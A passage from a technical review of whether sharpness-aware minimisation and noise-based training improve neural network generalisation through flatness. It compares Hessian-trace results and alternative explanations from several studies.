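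Ahn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in theory. They compared random perturbations with a SAM-like method that perturbs the weights along the gradient of a single example. For perturbations of equal length, the SAM-like method drifts towards a lower trace about n times as strongly, where n is the number of weights. This is because the expected curvature along a random direction is only the average over all directions, while an example's gradient points along the one direction in which its loss curves. To reach an approximately flat minimum with tolerance ε, random perturbations need on the order of 1/ε³ steps, and the SAM-like method needs about 1/(nε²) when n is large. The proof assumes a smooth loss and a start close to a minimum.

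To test this, they started a ResNet-18 from one of the bad solutions found by Liu and colleagues, which had 100% training accuracy but 48% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. SGD with a learning rate of 0.001 stayed at that solution. Both perturbation methods escaped it, the trace of the Hessian fell steadily, and test accuracy rose. The SAM-like method was more effective, even with a smaller perturbation. Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout, so a looser fit to the training data cannot explain the improvement.

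Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, offer a different explanation, based on splitting the Hessian into two parts:

- The Gauss–Newton part treats the network as if its outputs were linear in the weights. It is never negative for the usual losses.
- The second part comes from the curvature of the network's outputs. It can be negative, and it vanishes when the network fits the data perfectly.

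Researchers often ignore the part of the Hessian other than the Gauss–Newton part because it is small at the end of training, but noise training penalises the trace of both parts throughout the run. When Dauphin and colleagues penalised only the Gauss–Newton part, performance was similar to that of gradient penalties, which are close relatives of SAM. On this account, noise training does worse than these methods because it also suppresses something useful during training. Expected sharpness could then be a reasonable description of a trained network but a poor quantity to minimise from the first step.

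The second part of the Hessian depends on the activation function, and so does whether a gradient penalty improves accuracy. Without a penalty, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached 76.8% accuracy with either ReLU or GELU. Adding the penalty raised accuracy with GELU and lowered it with ReLU.

### Flatter without being better, and better without being flatter

In the fine-tuning table above, SAM, NSO and two other SAM variants all lowered the trace on Caltech-256, but their accuracy was two to three points lower than SGD's.

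Increasing SAM's radius too far can also reduce accuracy, even as the trace keeps falling. When Zhang and colleagues increased the radius from 0.001 to 0.02 on one of their image datasets, the trace fell from 4,920 to 3,159 and accuracy rose from 73.6% to 76.6%. At a radius of 0.05, the trace fell further, to 3,028, but accuracy dropped to 73.8%.

Li and colleagues plotted the loss of networks trained on CIFAR-10 along random directions, which is close to what expected sharpness measures. Noise training gave a flatter surface than SGD but did not improve accuracy. The surface also looked flatter than SAM's, although SAM was more accurate and had a much smaller top eigenvalue. Li and colleagues suggest that large noise had "over-smoothed" the solution and kept it from converging well.

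*Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) reports no correlation between test accuracy and the Hessian trace. Full-batch SAM with a large radius ended with a smaller trace but lower accuracy. The paper's analysis of linear models suggests a mechanism that does not involve flatness. When SAM perturbs the weights separately for each example, it lowers every example's score for its given label by an amount that does not depend on the loss. If that amount is 1, the gradient from an example with a score of 3 becomes 2.5 times as large, whereas the gradient from one with a score of −3, perhaps because its label is wrong, grows by only 3%. Training therefore gives relatively more influence to examples the network already fits, which are mostly correctly labelled. Most of this effect is lost when SAM uses a single perturbation for the whole training set.

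SAM's benefit also seems to depend on using the same examples for the uphill step and the update. When Li and colleagues used one batch for the uphill step and another for the update, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.48% to 78.30%, almost to the SGD result.

When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SAM, sharpness rose while accuracy improved, so a fall in expected sharpness cannot explain the gain.

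Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found that the effect of minimising sharpness on generalisation depends on the architecture and the data, even for two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings, they proved that the flattest solutions generalise. In others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and sharpness-minimising algorithms find bad solutions. In a third group, some of the flattest solutions also generalise badly, but the algorithms still find good ones. Low sharpness does not distinguish good solutions from bad ones in the third group, so something else about the algorithms must lead them to the good ones.
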